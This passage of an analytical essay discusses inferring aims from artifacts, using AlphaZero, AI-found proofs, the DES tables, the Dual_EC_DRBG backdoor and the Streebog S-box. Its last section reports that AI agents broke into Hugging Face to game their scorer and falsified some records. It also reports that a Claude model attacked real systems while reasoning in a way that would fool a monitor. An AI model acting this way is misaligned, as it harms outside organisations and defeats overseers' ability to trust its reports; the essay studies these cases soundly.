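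Schut and colleagues also suggest why AlphaZero's play looks strange. People learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, which affect the moves they consider. People also get tired, so they often simplify a winning position to finish it quickly. AlphaZero's training did not reward quick wins, so it sometimes chose slow ones. A spectator who assumed that it wanted to finish quickly, as a person would, might mistake those slow moves for hesitation. Even a spectator who knows that a player wants to win can mistake good moves for bad ones by being slightly wrong about what else the player wants.

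### Proofs that machines have found

Mathematical proofs allow a similar comparison, because an AI system can find a proof that no human has found and people can then try to understand it. Understanding a proof can be much easier than finding it. Aaronson's *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved* discusses a short human proof of a problem that other researchers had failed to solve for decades, and estimates that finding the proof was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than fully understanding it. So a maker can be far better than we are at finding things and still produce only things we can understand.

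One example is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in the late 2000s. It concerns polynomials whose value depends on a string of zeros and ones and always lies between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if the value varies appreciably from string to string, changing some single digit must have an appreciable effect on it, however long the string is. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a random string with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

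PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how a research system at Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased model from Anthropic, found a proof on the third day of its search. The company announced the result on 6 November 2026, after Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, had accepted it. Two days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he hadn't yet understood the proof, but that other experts had, and that four of them had already written an explanation of it.

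Those four were unusually well prepared, because in August they had proved a special case of the consequence for quantum computers. PSI notes that the new proof builds on ideas that mathematicians already had, and the experts told the company that it brought these together "in a rather magical way". Only the combination was new, much as AlphaZero's bishop move relied on weaknesses that every grandmaster knows about.

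A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released by OpenAI in October 2026, seemed much stranger at first. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even rough solutions to certain systems of equations. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for most of her career, read the proof on the first night. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her calling its central construction "some alien craziness". She found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI system, and complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied.

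About three weeks later, she was lecturing on the proof. According to Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), she had studied it closely with an AI model and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. The summary of her talk describes the alien construction as "Hadamard with a noise test", a variation on a code that specialists know well. Some of the original strangeness must therefore have come from the writing rather than the ideas.

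In late November 2026, mathematicians still could not read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it is millions of lines of Lean code with no explanation in ordinary language. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who produced it with the company's model Claude, said that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. He also said that most of it was probably unnecessary and that he had made it long partly as a joke. Its length is therefore poor evidence that its ideas are too hard for people to understand.

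People had a good chance of understanding each of these proofs. They had stated the theorems beforehand, so everyone knew what each proof was for. A proof also has to contain everything needed to check it, and Lean could confirm that each one worked before anybody understood why. An unfamiliar machine has none of these advantages, and if we don't know its purpose, we may not even be able to tell whether it is working.

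### The DES tables

Outsiders eventually caught up with the more knowledgeable maker of the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In the early 1970s, the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect unclassified information. IBM submitted one and discussed it with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The Bureau published the design in 1975, and it became a federal standard in 1977.

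DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks. In each of 16 rounds, it combines half the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight fixed tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The cipher's strength depends heavily on these tables because an attacker could undo everything else in a round with simple algebra.

The tables were public, but IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for their contents secret. IBM had also changed the tables after consulting the agency. Alan Konheim, who worked on the cipher at IBM, recalled that the company sent its tables to Washington and got different ones back, but Walter Tuchman, also on the team, insisted that the NSA had not dictated the design. In 1976, Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford reported patterns in the tables and warned that some of them might conceal a deliberate weakness. A Senate committee concluded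 in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but outsiders could not check this because much of the evidence was secret.

Their suspicion was reasonable, because a codebreaking agency has an obvious motive to weaken a cipher. But the patterns would also be expected if the agency had helped protect the cipher against an attack unknown to outsiders. Their failure to see an innocent reason was only weak evidence against one by Wykstra's condition, because the NSA knew much more about attacking ciphers than they did.

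In 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published such an attack. In *differential cryptanalysis*, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits and studies how the results differ. Two outputs from an S-box can differ in 16 ways, counting no difference. The attacker would learn nothing if all 16 were equally common, but if one is much more common than the rest, the attacker can trace it through several rounds and work out parts of the key. In the DES S-boxes, no change to the input produces any particular change in the output more than a quarter of the time.

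The attack easily broke many other ciphers of the period, but DES resisted it well. Biham and Shamir's best attack on the full cipher required 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or about 140 trillion. When they replaced the tables with random ones, or just rearranged the original eight, the cipher became much easier to break. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, confirmed that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team had kept its reasons secret because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack, which was useful against many other ciphers.

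The suspicious patterns had therefore been protecting the cipher. Outsiders had been able to study the tables for fifteen years, so they had enough data but lacked the idea of the attack. Once they had it, they could test whether the tables were specially suited to resisting the attack by trying other tables in their place, without relying on the designers' word. Coppersmith's account later confirmed their findings. If nobody outside had rediscovered the attack, the patterns would have remained consistent with either a hidden weakness or a hidden defence.

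Once outsiders caught up, they could also see the limits of the designers' knowledge. In 1993, Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that needed fewer messages than Biham and Shamir's. The tables had no special resistance to it, which suggests that the designers had not anticipated it.

Critics were right from the start about another part of the design, the key length. The DES key is only 56 bits long, a compromise reached after the NSA pressed for 48, according to the agency's own declassified history. Whitfield Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a 20-million-dollar machine could find a key by brute force in about a day. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than 250,000 dollars that found one in under three days. Outsiders could see this weakness without secret knowledge because anyone could count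 the possible keys. An agency that wanted a cipher its rivals could not break by a shortcut, but whose keys it could one day search itself, would have had reason both to strengthen the tables and to shorten the key.

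## Whether final aims can be told apart when they call for the same products

Outsiders eventually worked out why IBM had arranged the DES tables as it did. But we can know exactly what a product does without knowing what its maker ultimately wanted. If we watch a farmer plough, sow, weed and fence a field, we soon become sure she wants a crop, but we don't learn whether she will eat or sell it, because she would do the same work either way.

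Energy, money and knowledge are *convergent subgoals*, means that are useful for many different final aims. For example, a maker could use a power station to run a hospital, a telescope or an arms factory. If makers spend most of their effort on such means, most of what they leave behind will be consistent with almost any final aim.

### How means can reveal an end

A means is evidence for the aims it serves and against the aims it harms. If a farmer keeps planting while an occupying army seizes every harvest, starving the army is probably not her main aim. Her choice of crop can narrow down her aims. Malting barley suggests beer, and a plot with twenty kinds of vegetable suggests family meals. Side effects are also evidence. If her fertiliser kills the fish in the stream, she is probably not working for their sake. Even her habits of thought, such as checking grain prices every morning,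 may be a clue.

Trade removes much of this evidence. If the neighbours will exchange vegetables for barley at a fair rate, she can plant whatever suits her soil and swap it for what she wants. Her barley is then better evidence about the soil than about her plans. A medieval household needed wood for the stove, hay for the ox and a stream for the mill. It could not easily use one in place of another, so a stack of firewood showed that somebody wanted heat. A modern household can turn electricity into heat, light or movement, so its electricity supply shows very little about which it wants.

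Makers have a reason to want their resources to be interchangeable in this way. People invented generators, motors and batteries so that they could use whatever energy was easy to get for the work they needed done. A more capable maker has probably gone further, so its stores of energy and materials may reveal even less about its aims. This is compatible with the earlier example of the driver who knows every road, whose destination reveals her aim. Someone who saw her only at a petrol station would learn nothing about where she was going.

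An observer will also find products that serve many aims more often than the number of different kinds of such products would suggest. Suppose ten makers have different aims. Each builds five products that they all need, such as a power station and a road, and one that no other maker needs. Only five of the fifteen kinds of product are shared, but an observer who comes across one product at random will find a shared kind five times in six.

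The proportion could be higher still for an ambitious maker, which may spend a very long time preparing before it does anything specific to its aim. Nobody has measured how much of the work towards a typical aim is shared preparation. One reason to expect a lot is that physicists often need concepts that mathematicians have already developed for quite different reasons. Money and electricity are weaker evidence because the people who found so many uses for them have fairly similar aims.

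Observers are also best at recognising activities that serve aims like their own. Visitors who had never heard of music could work out what a concert hall's roof and heating were for, but might take the curved panels above the stage for decoration. Observers are therefore least likely to understand the parts that would best distinguish the maker's aims from their own.

Looking inside the maker may not reveal its final aim either. The engineers who design a power station don't need to know what people will use the electricity for, so a complete record of their reasoning might not include those uses. A maker that wanted electricity for its own sake could do the same calculations as one that wanted to run a telescope. A maker could also hide its final aim largely by working on things that everyone else wants too.

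The difference matters once circumstances change. If someone gave the farmer free food for life, she would probably stop farming if she farmed only to eat, but not if she farmed to earn money or because she loved the work. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means, and argue that even slight mixing can cause severe misalignment. Like the reward functions that fitted Ada's and Ben's walk, two accounts of the farmer's aims can fit everything she has done so far but imply different things about what would be good for her.

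### How much a telling product is worth

Suppose a maker wants either to study the stars or to grow as much food as possible, and we think the two equally likely. Whichever it wants, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will have built a power station by the time we arrive. The chance that it will have made a large, precisely curved mirror is 30 per cent if it wants to study the stars, but only 1 per cent if it wants to grow food.

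| What we find | Probability if it wants to study stars | Probability if it wants food | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power station | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |
| A mirror | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 to 1 for stars |
| No mirror | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.4 to 1 for food |

The power station does not change the odds, and neither would a hundred more if the two aims always made them equally likely. Exact equality is rare, however. If the probability of each power station were 0.9 under one aim and 0.88 under the other, a hundred of them would favour the first aim by about 9 to 1, provided the maker decided on each one independently. If it built them all from a single plan, they would be little more evidence than one power station.

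Finding a mirror is excellent evidence that the maker wants to study the stars, but seven in ten makers with that aim have not made one yet, and the absence of a mirror slightly favours the wrong aim. We start with one bit of uncertainty, and looking for a mirror removes only about 0.14 of a bit on average. If there were five different telling products, each with the same probabilities and independent of the others, a maker that wanted to study the stars would have left at least one of them 83 per cent of the time. If the probabilities for the mirror were instead 0.003 and 0.0001, finding one would still shift the odds thirtyfold, but a maker that wanted to study the stars would have left one only three times in a thousand.

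The strength of the argument about convergent subgoals depends on how often makers leave products that reveal their final aims. Humans leave many, including temples, toys and violins, partly because they rarely put off everything they enjoy until they have finished preparing. A maker that could wait for centuries might leave far fewer, but we have no sample of such makers to check this against.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

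Cryptography has a real case where designers with opposite aims could have published the same product. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a standard in 2006, stretches a short random number into a long series of numbers. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces its history.

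The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which mathematicians can define a way of adding points. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy. Working out the multiplier from the result is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

1. It calculates *s*Q and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate.
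2. It calculates *s*P, and that point's horizontal coordinate becomes the next secret number.

Now suppose that somebody knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. From one output, they can recover the point *s*Q by trying at most 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits. They then multiply it by *d*:

*d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P

Anyone who knows *d* can work out the generator's next secret number, and so everything it will produce afterwards. Such a *d* always exists, so the question is whether anyone knows it. The simplest way to make Q is to multiply P by a random number, which lets the designer easily calculate *d*. The designer publishes the same two points whether they throw the random number away or keep it to spy on people.

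Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described this possibility in August 2007. NIST kept the standard, writing that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'". The points themselves could not have supplied that evidence. But the generator was suspicious for other reasons: it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and its output was measurably biased. The designers could also have chosen Q by a public procedure that would have made it much harder for them to know *d*.

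Strong evidence of intent came only in September 2013, when newspapers reported on leaked memos from the NSA, the agency that had advised on DES. According to the *New York Times*, the memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and its effort to get the standard adopted internationally was described in them as "a challenge in finesse". That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA 10 million dollars to make the generator the default in its software. According to a 2004 email made public in 2014, the NSA had also "kyboshed" the idea of choosing Q by a safer method, and one of the people working on the standard was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

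Richard George, a former NSA official, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose anything so slow, and was happy for others to substitute their own points. Yet under NIST's rules, a product could get government certification only if it used the published points. Bernstein and colleagues know of no public comment from the NSA on that rule or on the payment to RSA.

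The value of *d* is still not public. To demonstrate the attack on real software, researchers had to replace Q with a point for which they knew the corresponding number. Their experiments proved that the weakness was usable, but the evidence about the NSA's aim comes from memos, emails and payments, which an observer with only the generator would not have.

### The table in Streebog and Kuznyechik

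Two Russian cryptographic standards, Streebog (since 2012), which condenses a message into a short fingerprint, and Kuznyechik (since 2015), which encrypts messages, use the same S-box, a table that replaces each of the 256 possible eight-bit values with another. Outsiders have found overwhelming evidence that somebody chose the table's structure deliberately, but they still don't know why.

There are about 2^1684 such tables. The cryptographer Léo Perrin (2019), in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, showed that this one belongs to a small family that he named TKlog, whose members all follow a simple mathematical rule. The family has only about 2^82.6 members, so the probability that a table chosen at random belongs to it is:

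2^82.6 / 2^1684 ≈ 2^−1601

In *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Perrin compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

The designers had not disclosed any such structure. After Perrin and his colleagues had published two earlier, more complicated descriptions of the table, Shishkin and Marshalko replied on behalf of the project in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box* (2018). They wrote that the designers had found the table by a pseudo-random search for resistance to known attacks, that "No secret structure was enforced", and that any table has many possible descriptions. When Perrin published the simpler TKlog description, the designers called it a coincidence. In October 2019, the table's alleged designer told Perrin that he had unfortunately lost the program that generated it.

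A search for good tables could favour structured ones, but only among the tables it tried. If it tried a trillion trillion random tables, or about 2^80, the chance that any of them belonged to the TKlog family would be about 2^−1521. Perrin also identified the pattern after studying the table, as Piazzi Smyth did with the pyramid, so we should allow for other patterns he might have found. If a trillion trillion other families of the same size would have impressed him just as much, the chance that any of the tables belonged to one of these families would still be only about 2^−1441.

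Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian (2019) conclude in *Anomalies and Vector Space Search* that truly random tables always have essentially the same cryptographic properties and the same lack of structure. The designers' account could be true only in the narrow sense that they picked at random from within the structured family. Perrin compares this to someone who promises five random numbers between 0 and 1,000,000 and then rolls a die five times.

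None of this shows what the structure is for. It might make the table easier to build into hardware, but other people could use it that way only if the designers published it. It might instead conceal a weakness. The table maps a simple partition of the inputs onto a simple partition of the outputs, and Arnaud Bannier had shown that a certain type of back door requires a table that does something similar. But the match is not exact, and Perrin has found no attack that uses the structure. *On the Impossibility of an Invariant Attack on Kuznyechik* (2023) reports that the structure does not enable the kind of attack examined there, but this does not rule out other kinds.

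The tiny probability is therefore evidence against chance, but it doesn't favour a back door over a harmless reason that would have produced the same table. The designers' secrecy is some evidence of a bad motive, but it is limited because IBM and the NSA were just as secretive about tables that protected DES. Perrin adds that someone else may have interfered with the design, and that no outsider knows for certain who made the table. He recommends against using the algorithms until the designers explain themselves fully, which is sensible whatever their aim was.

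### Judging motive from what agents wrote

Investigators of AI systems often have better evidence than leaked memos, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They might have been looking for solutions to the exercises, or for information that would help them try to fool the program that scored them. Either aim would explain the break-in.

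METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another, and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. It examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and most of them gave several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
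|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have mentioned both the scoring program and solutions, so counting mentions hardly separates the two aims. METR found that about 60 per cent of the agents mainly wanted to understand or reach the scoring program, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records. This division was often unclear, since an agent might want records of other attempts in order to learn about scoring. Two-thirds of the agents also wanted general access, which is a convergent subgoal, and many had no clear idea of how the attack would help them.

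The records also revealed false beliefs that would have been hard to infer from the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they wrongly thought the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. An observer who knew how the scoring worked but had not read the agents' reasoning would have struggled to see why they were still looking for a way to cheat.

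Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. This is some evidence that they wanted to help, since agents that cared only about their own scores would be less likely to take that risk. It is weaker evidence for the several agents that believed they had already ruined their chances, one of which wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero," because they thought they had little to lose.

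METR used AI agents to sort most of this material and did not have time to check in detail how they classified motives. The model that did the sorting had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The agents had also deliberately falsified actions in about 7 per cent of the records, though the cases METR found were all small and obvious tests.

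Written reasoning can mislead even when nobody has tampered with it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation, and the company at first accepted this as the explanation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

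The model might have attacked because it was convinced the targets were simulated, or because it wanted to finish the exercise and cared too little whether they were real. To compare these explanations, Anthropic's researchers edited the record of the incident and reran the model from that point. At one stage, they added evidence that the target was real, and the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model went ahead about 45 per cent of the time, with or without the new evidence. If a sincere belief that the targets were simulated had been the main cause, the attacks should have become rarer.

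When the model was told outright in a message that the system was live on the public internet, it never continued by the same route, so it was not wholly indifferent to real harm. In 22 per cent of reruns, though, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly concluded this at only about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in a biased way that let it continue, and had been reckless about the consequences, but found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise.

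These experiments resemble dropping a large green ball into Sober's toy, and they were possible only because the researchers could still run the model. They are imperfect because a model may behave differently when someone has edited its past. Anthropic's researchers say they still trust written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. Yet they found that a monitoring system that read the model's reasoning would have missed this incident, because the reasoning would have led it to conclude that the targets were simulated.

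Written reasoning can also leave out an agent's reason for an action. Anthropic notes that language models do not always write down everything they are thinking.
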